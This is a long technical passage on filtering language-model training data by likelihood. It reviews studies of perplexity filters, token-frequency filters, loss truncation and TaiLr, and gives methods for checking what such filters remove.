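Wenzek and colleagues found that journalism and other well-written text had low perplexity, while pages of keyword lists had high perplexity. But the high-perplexity pages also included valid text with a vocabulary far from Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. They called perplexity a relatively good proxy for quality, but decided not to remove any pages based on their scores.

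Their observation concerns informal writing and jargon, but the same mechanism would affect dialects. Spellings and constructions that are normal in a dialect may be rare in Wikipedia, so they raise the loss in every sentence, and averaging over the document doesn't remove the difference. Separate cut-offs for each language don't help if the pipeline labels the dialect as the standard language. A cut-off based on good text in the right language can still be too strict, and *BhashaKritika* had to raise some of its cut-offs for this reason.

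A perplexity filter can remove most of a genre because its text is too predictable. When Ankner and colleagues kept the high-perplexity half of the Pile, the shares of code from GitHub and papers from arXiv and PubMed Central each fell by at least a factor of three, while the shares of two web sources nearly doubled. Because they kept only half the data, at most about a sixth of the code and papers remained. Keeping the low-perplexity half would have raised the share of code and papers instead. Filtering a mixed corpus by perplexity therefore selects partly by genre, whichever end the developer cuts.

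The removed text mattered for symbolic problems, which include arithmetic, logic and code. In all four of Ankner and colleagues' comparisons, filtering lowered the score on these problems while raising the overall average. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, the symbolic score fell from 4.9 to 2.9.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, found a larger drop in symbolic score. They ranked the documents in a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma by perplexity and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the middle half. Its symbolic score was 7.9, compared with 13.2 for a model trained on unfiltered data. The overall average rose here too, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

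Ranking each genre separately, as CCNet does with languages, could prevent this. A second experiment by Seo and colleagues gives the idea some support. They filtered a corpus made up almost entirely of code, so the perplexity filter couldn't improve its ranking by removing code as a genre. The average symbolic score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 9.5 to 11.2, but the score of a 137-million-parameter model fell from 10.2 to 9.8. Filters that compare two models instead try to cancel out the difficulty of each text.

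### Repetitive text that scores well

Removing only high-perplexity documents leaves in junk that is easy to predict. Suppose a page repeats a 20-token notice 50 times. If the average loss per token is 3.0 in the first copy and 0.05 in each of the other 49, the page's average loss is 0.11 and its perplexity is 1.1. A filter that keeps low-perplexity documents would rank the page near the top. Seo and colleagues describe such repetitive or patterned noise as a known weakness of perplexity filters.

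How much repetition within a page lowers its perplexity depends on the scoring model. A neural model can use earlier copies of a passage to predict the next one. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens and fixed counts, so it gives the second copy about the same loss as the first. Repetition therefore affects the scores from CCNet's 5-gram models less, although a page full of very common phrases can still get a low perplexity.

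Marion and colleagues got poor results from training on the lowest-perplexity text, which is consistent with this, and the results were even worse when larger models did the scoring. But their data had already passed filters against repetitive documents, so crude repetition probably doesn't explain the result. Some of the text may have been sound but too easy for a model to learn much from.

*SynthCoder*, the code-completion project, protects against both kinds of failure by discarding the most and least probable 5 per cent of its fine-tuning examples. This is sensible when a developer has no evidence about which end is worse. It still removes good text from genres at either extreme, so it doesn't replace separate cut-offs for genres and languages.

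### A filter based on word frequency

Seo and colleagues ran their experiments to test a cheaper rival to perplexity. The log-probability of a token in context equals the logarithm of its overall frequency plus a term for how much the context raises or lowers its probability. Their filter uses only the frequency, which requires counting tokens but no language model. For a document $d$ it computes

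$$\mu_d = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in d}\,\log f(x), \qquad \sigma_d = \operatorname{std}_{x \in d}\, f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the share of all tokens in the corpus that are $x$. It then discards the documents whose $\mu_d$ or $\sigma_d$ is farthest from the median.

The idea relies on the linguistic observation that normal sentences mix common function words with rarer content words in fairly stable proportions. Documents that consist mostly of line breaks have an unusually high $\mu_d$. Documents full of special characters, or in a language that is rare in the corpus, have an unusually low $\mu_d$. Lists of nouns outside sentences tend to have an unusual $\sigma_d$. When Seo and colleagues flagged 10 per cent of documents by $\mu_d$ and 10 per cent by perplexity, nearly half of the flagged documents were the same.

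One study compared five ways of choosing 3 billion tokens from Dolma, using 20 tasks scored so that random guessing gets 0. DSIR, one of the five, selects documents whose words and word pairs resemble those in Wikipedia and a collection of books.

| Filter | Average, 137M model | Average, 1.5B model | Symbolic tasks, 1.5B model | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.8 | 13.2 | – |
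| Classifier (fastText) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.9 | 3.6 hours |
| DSIR | 5.6 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 4 hours |
| Perplexity, middle half | 5.3 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Token frequency | 6.7 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 0.25 hours |

The frequency filter had the best average at both model sizes. In the larger model, perplexity filtering did slightly better on world knowledge and common sense, but much worse on language understanding and symbolic problems. Perplexity filtering took 216 GPU-hours, of which 160 were spent training a scoring model. A developer who already had a suitable model could skip that training, but the remaining 56 GPU-hours are still far more than the quarter of an hour of counting that the frequency filter needed.

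In this comparison, perplexity beat the classifier for the larger model, contrary to the result in *DataComp-LM*. But the two studies trained their classifiers on different examples of good text. Seo and colleagues used Wikipedia and books, and Wikipedia had also been a poor choice in *DataComp-LM*. The scores in this comparison are also all low, because the main models trained on only about 6 billion tokens. In further tests with up to 12 billion tokens and a model of 3 billion parameters, the frequency filter still beat perplexity.

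Token counts don't depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling a document leaves $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ unchanged, though it would normally raise the document's perplexity sharply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't detect nonsense with a normal balance of common and rare words. Many of the documents that only perplexity flagged were of this kind, with text that looked like ordinary sentences but was meaningless.

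The frequency filter also flags a disproportionate share of text in minority languages. In a test meant to flag the most extreme tenth of documents, it flagged nearly all the Chinese text when there was only 1 per cent as much Chinese as English. Once the share passed 20 per cent, it flagged about a tenth of the Chinese text, no more than chance. It flagged 50 per cent of the Turkish text at the smallest share and 20 per cent at the larger one. Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a few pages. But a developer who wants the model to know some of a rare language has a reason to count and filter that language separately.

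### Perplexity and the influence of single examples

All these experiments test a filter by training a model on everything the filter kept. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined training examples one at a time. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. They then took 20,000 new samples in ten programming languages, trained the model for a single step on each one and measured how much its loss on programming tasks fell. This fall is the sample's influence, and a positive value means the sample helped.

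When Xing and colleagues continued training the model on the 10,000 samples with the highest influence, it did better on most tasks than when they used the other 10,000. Perplexity did not identify these samples. When they grouped samples by perplexity, the average influence of most groups was between −0.0004 and 0. Individual samples varied more, with standard deviations of roughly 0.0004 to 0.0024 within a language. The relationship between perplexity and influence also changed with the task. For Java problems, samples with low or high perplexity were slightly more useful than those in the middle. For a set of data-science problems, influence first rose with perplexity and then fell.

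Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the educational value of each sample, but like perplexity, its ratings didn't separate useful samples from harmful ones. Any single ranking would be unlikely to work well, because samples that helped with one set of problems often had no effect on another or worsened performance on it. The influence of samples also changed as the model learned. Influence rankings at 20 billion and 100 billion training tokens had a correlation of only 0.26, so a score computed once before training can't match both.

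The study is strong evidence that perplexity is a poor guide to which code a partly trained model should train on next. It is weaker evidence against perplexity filters, because Xing and colleagues didn't train a model on data selected by perplexity, and the effect of one training step may differ from the effect of removing a whole class of bad files.

### Large models and unfiltered text

The benefit of filtering also depends on how much data and computing power a developer has. Ankner and colleagues found that perplexity filtering stopped helping when data was so scarce that training without filtering already took more than two passes over it. Filtering out half the text then meant more than four passes over the rest. When they trained the smaller model on five times as many tokens, the gain from filtering Dolma fell from 1.5 points to 0.8, though on the Pile it hardly changed.

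In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which dataset gives the best model if computing power is no constraint. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | pages with at least two common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | pages without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
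| English | pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after deduplication and the classifier from *DataComp-LM* | 2.1% |

None of the five filters scores text by its likelihood, so the experiment is evidence about filtering in general but doesn't show how well a perplexity filter would have worked.

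Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on each version, for up to 100 billion tokens in some runs, which meant repeating the same text many times. They measured the average loss on three collections of cleaner English text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered sample never gave a loss as low as training on any of the first four filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, even though most of that text wasn't in English.

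The filtered versions may have done worse because they were too small, since the strictest had only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample still led to better results for large enough models. Scores on question-answering tasks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

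They then deliberately added junk, both random strings of letters arranged like words and other web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the harm shrank as models grew. With 330 million parameters, adding twice as much shuffled text as real text eventually improved the model. Adding eight times as much had not done so by the end of training, though the loss was still falling. Mohri and colleagues suggest that models can still learn from a shuffled page which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". The one drawback they found was worse prediction of a document's first tokens, where the model doesn't yet have enough context to distinguish shuffled text from real text.

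Shuffled text is a standard example of what a perplexity filter should catch. But a large model apparently learns to recognise such text and keep it from affecting its predictions elsewhere, which weakens one argument for filtering. False text that looks normal is harder to recognise, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to do real harm. An example would be many pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen.

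They give a simple model of when removing such text helps. Suppose that a trained model predicts by a vote among similar training contexts, a share $P$ of which continue correctly. If a filter keeps a fraction $k_r$ of the correct examples and $k_w$ of the wrong ones, the loss on the correct answer falls by

$$-\log\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{k_w}{k_r}\right)$$

The loss falls only if the filter removes wrong examples at a higher rate than correct ones. If it keeps 90 per cent of correct examples and 10 per cent of wrong ones ($k_r = 0.9$, $k_w = 0.1$), the loss falls by 0.59 when half the examples are wrong, but by only 0.05 when 6 per cent are. A perplexity filter that mostly removed unusual but correct text could keep a larger share of the wrong examples than of the correct ones, which would make predictions worse.

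Wrong statements may be rare enough for the smaller figure to be realistic. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to test questions and had GPT-5 mini judge them. On average, 2.03 pages supported the correct answer to an astronomy question and 0.14 contradicted it. The search found similar ratios for biology and medical genetics, and no contradicting pages for world religions. They call the study very brief, and it covers only topics with distinctive keywords.

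For now, few developers can skip filtering. The larger the sample of web text, the more passes a model needs over it before the unfiltered version gives better results. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat the RefinedWeb version, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would do better at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs, and ten times the level projected for 2030 in one forecast they cite. They expect filtering to still matter below $10^{30}$ operations.

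## Dropping high-loss examples during training

Perplexity filters score text once, before training begins. But a model also computes a loss for every example it trains on, so developers can use those losses to skip bad examples during training with almost no extra computation. Researchers have tested this mainly on tasks where the model produces text from a given input, such as translating a sentence or writing a headline for an article.

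### Why one wrong example does so much harm

Log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives a probability of zero to anything in its training data, its average loss is infinite, so it must give some probability to everything in the data, including the errors. Suppose a context appears 100 times, followed by the right word 99 times and by a wrong word once. A model that gives the wrong word a probability of one in a million has an average loss of 0.138. If it gives the wrong word a probability of 1 per cent instead, the average falls to 0.056, the lowest possible value. Minimizing log loss therefore trains a model to repeat errors as often as they occur in the data.

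The harm can spread if the model is too simple to fit the good and bad data separately. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) fits a single bell curve to numbers that form one large group and a small, distant group of outliers. The curve with the lowest log loss peaks between the two groups, where there is hardly any data.

The gradient shows how strongly a single token changes the model. A language model first computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. With $y$ as the target token,

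$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad -\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

Differentiating the first term of the loss with respect to $z_i$ gives $p_i$. The second term contributes −1, for the target token only. The gradient is therefore the predicted distribution minus the target vector, which has a 1 for the target token and 0 everywhere else:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

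A training step raises the target token's score in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. The error norm is the length of the loss gradient with respect to these scores, and it can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$.

As the target token's probability falls, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score $z_y$ approaches 1 in size but never exceeds it. Papers on noisy data often describe the gradient as growing without limit because they write it as $-\nabla p/p$, but $\nabla p$ also contains a factor of $p$, since $\partial p_y/\partial z_y = p_y(1-p_y)$, and the two cancel. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. If the target's probability falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000, the loss rises from 3.0 to 9.9, but the size of this gradient rises only from 0.95 to almost 1. The change in the model's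 weights also depends on how sensitive the scores are to those weights, which varies from token to token.

Even with this limit, a wrong token has a disproportionate effect. A token that the model predicts with 99 per cent probability has a pull of 0.01, so one very improbable error pulls as hard as 100 such tokens. A correct word that the model hasn't learned yet pulls just as hard. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, consider this strong pull an advantage of log loss, because it makes a model learn facts to which it first gave a low probability.

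### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which drops the examples with the highest losses during training. They tested it mainly on Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35 per cent contained facts that the article text didn't support. One headline gave Thursday as the day of a Microsoft software release, although the text named no day. The unsupported headlines had an average total loss of 34.3 under an ordinary model, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80 per cent of the headlines with a loss above 40 were unsupported.

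Training has three steps:

1. The model trains on all the data with ordinary log loss. On Gigaword, this warm-up took the first 100,000 of 200,000 updates.
2. The program keeps a histogram of the losses of the last 10,000 examples. From this it estimates the cut-off that separates the fraction $c$ with the highest losses from the rest.
3. For the remaining updates, the program sets the loss of every example above the cut-off to zero, so that the example has no effect on the model. It re-estimates the cut-off every 10,000 examples.

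The warm-up is necessary because losses at the start of training are a poor guide to data quality. *Regularly Truncated M-Estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) gives the usual reason for trusting them later, which is that neural networks learn general patterns first and so fit correct examples before incorrect ones, as long as most examples are correct. The warm-up also lets the model learn grammar and style from headlines that it will later skip.

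Kang and Hashimoto used $c = 0.6$ for headlines. By their definition, this drops 60 per cent of the data, so at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines would have been fully supported. The meaning of $c$ is somewhat unclear, though, because their best result on a second task, writing restaurant descriptions, came from $c = 0.9$, which would make more sense if $c$ were the share kept.

Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Ilia and Aziz used the same measure to compare models with people's guesses. Here $\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$ compares distributions over whole texts, $q$ for people and $p$ for the model. If a text is equally likely to come from a person or the model, the best possible classifier misidentifies its source with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, so it can only guess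 when the distance is 0 and is always right when the distance is 1. They prefer this measure because text that nobody can distinguish from human text must be equally good, and because it is robust to noise. For example, a model that gives zero probability to a bad 1 per cent of the data and fits the rest perfectly has a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the data, but an infinite log loss.

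Total variation is hard to minimise directly because nobody knows $q$. Kang and Hashimoto therefore use log loss to bound it. If $q_c$ is the distribution left after dropping any fraction $c$ of the data, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q_c\,\|\,p) + 2c + c^2$$

The bound is useful only for small $c$. Total variation is at most 1, and the right-hand side exceeds 1 when $c$ is above about 0.41, so the bound guarantees nothing at $c = 0.6$. The bound also holds whichever examples the developer drops, so choosing those with the highest loss is a heuristic, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

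Kang and Hashimoto added rejection sampling at generation time for users who want only reliable headlines. The model writes many headlines for an article, and the program picks one at random from the most probable tenth.

They measured the results with HUSE, which trains a classifier to distinguish human headlines from the model's. The classifier uses crowd workers' ratings of how typical each headline seems and the model's probability for it. A score of 1 means the classifier can't tell the two kinds of headline apart, and 0 means it always can. HUSE also gives separate scores for quality and diversity. In another survey, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article.

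| Training and generation | HUSE | Quality | Diversity | Factual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Loss truncation, random sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | – |
| Ordinary, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Human headlines | – | – | – | 3.63 |

Loss truncation alone clearly improved quality but reduced diversity, so the overall HUSE score rose by only 0.03. Headlines generated using both loss truncation and rejection sampling were rated slightly more factual than human headlines, which is plausible because a third of the human headlines contain unsupported facts. The comparison doesn't include rejection sampling from an ordinary model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping data.

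### Errors with ordinary losses

Later tests on other datasets were less favourable. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, fine-tuned a pretrained summarisation model on five datasets, dropping the 20 per cent of examples with the highest loss. They counted an output as unsupported if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition missing from the source.

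| Dataset | Unsupported outputs, ordinary training | Unsupported outputs, loss truncation | Average loss of unsupported and supported training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 0.651 and 0.437 |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 0.080 and 0.032 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 0.055 and 0.034 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 0.134 and 0.112 |
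| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 0.049 and 0.043 |

The last column shows losses after one pass over the data. Before fine-tuning, the two groups' losses did not differ significantly, so a pretrained model still needed a warm-up. Even after that pass, the losses overlapped heavily. Loss truncation helped least on XSum, where the two groups' losses were closest.

Dropping high-loss examples can miss factual errors, partly because a single wrong name or date has little effect on the loss of the whole text, as in document filtering. Errors that follow a pattern are also easy to learn. For example, many Cochrane summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that is not in the source. Once the model has learned the phrase, only the date is hard to predict.

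Flores and Cohan therefore tried scoring each example only by the loss on its names, numbers and similar tokens. On Cochrane, this reduced unsupported outputs from 42.7 to 20.6 per cent, but it also lowered ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, from 37.6 to 21.8. On XSum, unsupported names had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), and the new scoring made the results slightly worse.

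### Down-weighting tokens with TaiLr

Dropping an example also discards its good tokens. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) instead reports a method that drops only the high-loss tokens, after 5,000 steps of ordinary training. The resulting model's summaries were more factual than those of an ordinarily trained model.

TaiLr, a method that Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, keeps every token but multiplies its loss by a weight:

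$$w = \frac{p}{g + (1-g)\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's current probability for the target token and $g$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $g = 0$ every weight is 1, as in ordinary training. At $g = 1$ the weight is $p$, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). When $g$ is small, a token with $p = g$ gets a weight of about one half.

Ji and colleagues derived the weight from the total variation distance at each token. Computing this distance requires the true distribution of next tokens, but the data contains only one token drawn from it. When many next tokens are plausible, that token gives a very noisy estimate of the distribution. They therefore estimate the distribution by mixing the one-hot vector for the observed token, with weight $g$, and the model's own prediction, with weight $1-g$. A smaller $g$ makes the estimate less noisy but biases it towards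 what the model already predicts.

With $g = 0.1$, the weight has this effect on a likely and an unlikely token:

| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Pull on the target's score, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Pull on the target's score, TaiLr | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training updates the model almost twice as strongly on the unlikely token as on the likely one, while TaiLr updates it less strongly on the unlikely token. TaiLr's smaller update helps if the unlikely token is an error, but a valid word with the same probability gets the same weight.

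TaiLr can remove a valid word from the model's predictions. Its gradient is the same as that of the loss $-\log(g+(1-g)p)/(1-g)$, which stays finite when $p$ is zero. Suppose that 95 per cent of writers use one word in a context and 5 per cent use another. The ordinary training loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly those shares. With $g = 0.1$, predicting them gives an average TaiLr loss of 0.156, while giving the rarer word no probability reduces it to 0.128. If 20 words are equally common, the best prediction still gives each 5 per cent, so the main danger is to words that are much rarer than their alternatives. Ji and colleagues also set a minimum weight, intended for early training, which would keep the rarer word's probability above zero.

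The TaiLr paper compares its method with ordinary training and loss truncation on three tasks. ROUGE-L is an overlap score like BLEU, and Mauve measures how closely the distribution of a model's texts matches that of human texts.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | TaiLr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | BLEU | 34.27 | 34.48 | 35.05 |
| Gigaword headlines | ROUGE-L | 35.70 | 35.85 | 36.24 |
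| Stories written from a title | Mauve | 56.42 | 45.35 | 64.64 |

Loss truncation did badly on stories partly because long stories have a high total loss, so it dropped them and the model learned to write very short ones. TaiLr did well on all three tasks, but only with very different settings for different tasks. The best $g$ was about 0.1 for translation and about 0.00001 for stories. At the lower setting, a token with a probability of 0.05 keeps 99.98 per cent of its weight, so TaiLr hardly affects moderately unlikely words.

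### When high loss is a good reason to drop data

Both methods are worthwhile only when the data is substantially noisy. Loss truncation drops the same fraction of examples however clean the data is, so on clean data it can only remove good ones. Even when the data is known to be noisy, it may not help. In translation tests for *Error Norm Truncation*, Li and colleagues found that loss truncation scored 1.7 BLEU points below ordinary training when they added 10 per cent untranslated text, and 0.8 above it when they added 50 per cent.

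The model must also already be competent at the task. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive mathematical pretraining, on worked solutions. Skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 22.7 to 38.2. They also fine-tuned a general Qwen model of the same size on a kind of text puzzle absent from its pretraining data. It solved 35 per cent of the puzzles when trained with ordinary log loss, but none when they weighted each token's loss by its probability, as TaiLr does at $g = 1$. The target tokens had an average probability of about 0.01 before fine-tuning, so the weights removed nearly all of the training signal.

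An example's score changes as the model learns. *Error Norm Truncation* argues that a model trained from scratch repeatedly memorises and forgets individual examples, so the same example can look good at one step and bad at another. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. Without a minimum weight, TaiLr at $g = 0.1$ would then multiply every loss by about 0.0002, and the model would learn almost nothing. But if the warm-up is too long, the model may memorise the errors, which then have a low loss. Developers therefore have to tune the length of the warm-up or the minimum weight.

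The paper's objection about open contexts also applies to both methods. Suppose two correct headlines each have ten tokens. If the model considers two tokens equally likely at every position in the first headline and 20 in the second, their total losses are 6.9 and 30. The second loss is close to the Gigaword average for unsupported headlines, even though the headline is correct. Li and colleagues developed Error Norm Truncation to account for how the model divides probability among tokens other than the one in the text.

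This objection matters less for headlines than for stories. "Thursday" has a high loss because nothing in the article predicts it, which is also why it doesn't belong in the headline. In a story, most of what happens can't be predicted from the title, and readers want it that way.

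## Testing whether low-probability data is bad

A developer considering a likelihood filter can check what it would remove before deleting anything. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plot probability against entropy and read samples | what kinds of text get a low probability | whether a context is open or the model lacks a fact |
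| Count the errors in a random sample of flagged tokens | what share of the flags are right | how many errors the filter misses |
| Plant known errors | what share of those errors the filter finds | how well it finds natural errors |
| Compare with a larger model | which flagged tokens a better model predicts | whether the text is true |
| Have several people judge the same examples | whether an unusual choice is an error or a valid alternative | errors that the readers don't recognise |

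### Plotting probability against entropy

For each token in a sample of the data, the developer plots the probability of the target token against the entropy of the model's prediction. The 20 most probable tokens are enough to estimate the entropy. Diao, Yang and colleagues found in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) that this estimate had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact value.

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
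|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | text the model predicts confidently, including repetition | almost nothing |
| **Low probability** | misprints, false statements, and correct text that the model firmly expected to be different | open contexts, unlearned facts, and errors in either |

The top right corner is nearly empty because a high target probability mathematically limits the entropy. If the target token has a probability of 0.9, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the entropy then can't exceed about 1.4, compared with an overall maximum of 10.8.

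The developer then reads perhaps 50 tokens from each corner, with enough surrounding text to judge them. It helps to decide beforehand whether "bad" means wrong or merely useless. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, counts fillers such as "umm" as noise in the high-entropy region. But the speaker may have said "umm", so a reader looking for errors would not mark it as bad.

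Diao and colleagues call tokens with low probability and low entropy confident conflicts. Some of these tokens are correct, although they are the natural place to look for errors. In the paper's illustration, the training text has "truncated icosahedron" where the model assigns high probability to "ball", and both terms can be right for the same object.

They also plotted text that a model had generated itself, and it lacked the cluster of confident conflicts found in fine-tuning data from other sources. This is expected, because a model that gives one token a probability of 0.99 generates a different token there only once in 100 times. A plot of the model's own output therefore shows how many confident conflicts arise by chance. If the training data has more, its writers had different habits or knowledge from the model, but they weren't necessarily wrong.

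A training experiment also suggests that text can be useful even where the model confidently predicts something else. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions with correct answers. Ordinary training raised its average benchmark score from 68.3 to 69.4, but training without the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy lowered it to 65.6. Many of the omitted tokens must have had a high probability, but such tokens hardly affect training, so the tokens that conflicted with a confident prediction probably account for most of the difference.

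In the high-entropy corner, the plot doesn't show whether many continuations are plausible or the model hasn't learned a fact. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that neither likelihood nor per-token entropy alone can distinguish the two cases.

### What share of the flags are right

The share of a filter's flags that are correct depends on how much of the data is noise. In an example with invented figures, a filter scores 1,000,000 tokens and flags those below a cut-off, which include 90 per cent of the noise and 15 per cent of the clean tokens.

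| | 1% of tokens are noise | 20% of tokens are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise flagged | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| Clean tokens flagged | 148,500 | 120,000 |
| All tokens flagged | 157,500 | 300,000 |
| Share of flags that are noise | 5.7% | 60% |
| Noise left among unflagged tokens | 0.12% | 2.9% |

The filter is equally good at telling noise from clean text in both columns. If $\pi$ is the share of noise in the data, $r$ the share of noise that the filter flags and $f$ the share of clean tokens that it flags, then

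$$\text{share of flags that are noise} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.15$, half the flagged tokens are noise when 14 per cent of the data is noise. If only 1 per cent of the data were noise, the filter could flag only 0.9 per cent of clean tokens, instead of 15 per cent, to reach the same share.

A filter can be worth using even if most of the text it flags is good. In the first column, it removes nine-tenths of the noise, which might justify losing 15 per cent of the good text if the noise is very harmful and good text is plentiful. But the good text it removes isn't a random sample, and may include most of a genre.

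A developer can estimate the share of correct flags by reading a random sample of flagged tokens. If the true share is 5.7 per cent, a sample of 200 will usually contain between 5 and 18 errors, easily distinguished from the 120 or so expected in the second column. Estimating how much the filter misses requires a far larger sample of unflagged tokens, because with 0.12 per cent noise, a sample of 200 would contain no errors about four times in five.

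### Planting known errors

Planted errors solve this problem because the developer knows where they are.

1. Take a sample of text that is as clean as possible.
2. Corrupt a chosen share of it and record which parts changed. Useful corruptions include shuffling words, swapping answers between questions, copying the source in place of a translation, and changing a name or a number.
3. Score the sample with the model and cut-off intended for the real data.
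4. For each kind of error, measure the share that the filter flags ($r$). Measure also the share of untouched text that it flags ($f$).

Li and colleagues planted untranslated text in this way for their translation experiments. If the scoring model is the one being trained, the errors have to go into its training data, because the model may memorise them, which would lower their loss. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on web text with added random noise and tracked the loss on the noise during training.

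The share of correct flags in such a test depends on how many errors the developer plants. In the illustrative example, 86 per cent of the filter's flags would be correct if half the tokens were planted errors. The developer should therefore take only $r$ and $f$ from the test and combine them with a realistic estimate of $\pi$. The measured $f$ will be slightly too high if the "clean" sample also contains errors.

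How easy bad data is to detect also depends on the kind of error. Shuffled text is easy to find because nearly every token in it is improbable. Copied text can have a low loss, but a program can find it by comparing it with the source. "Stockholm is the capital of Norway" is harder to detect because it differs from a true sentence by one word, and its grammar and vocabulary are normal. The scoring model can flag it only if it has learned the fact.

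In *Donkii*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) tested likelihood scores on planted and natural errors in three datasets of free-text instructions with example answers. In P3, they planted empty answers, answers from a weak model, answers to other questions, and prompts with half the text missing. For natural errors, they used mistakes that reviewers had corrected in Super-Natural Instructions before its release, and mistakes that volunteers had later corrected in Alpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model. Three annotators had to agree that the natural errors were real.

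They trained T5 models of four sizes on each dataset and ranked the examples by their perplexity or average token probability over the course of training. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are errors, averaged over all cut-offs from finding a few errors to finding them all. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of errors in the test set. The table gives each method's best result across the four model sizes.

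| Dataset | Errors | Random order | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | planted | 50.0% | 76.1% | 84.3% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | natural | 34.9% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | natural | 45.1% | 54.5% | 55.4% |

Average probability beat a random order by 34 points on the planted errors, but by only 10 to 13 on the natural ones. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that results on planted errors are optimistic. The smaller gain also depended on choosing the right model. On Super-Natural Instructions, average probability scored 30.3 per cent with the smallest T5, below a random order.

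Average probability likely did better than perplexity because one very improbable word can raise an answer's perplexity a lot but hardly changes the average probability of a long answer.

Some kinds of error were much easier to find than others. Among the planted errors, average probability scored 89 per cent on wrong answers and 68 per cent on incomplete prompts. More than half of the Alpaca errors were either leftovers such as placeholder text or answers that repeated the instruction. On these it scored 49.8 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent for a random order. It did better on factual and arithmetic mistakes, scoring 55.7 per cent compared with 29.8 per cent for a random order. This is evidence that likelihood can catch some fluent errors, but the test contained only 14 such mistakes.

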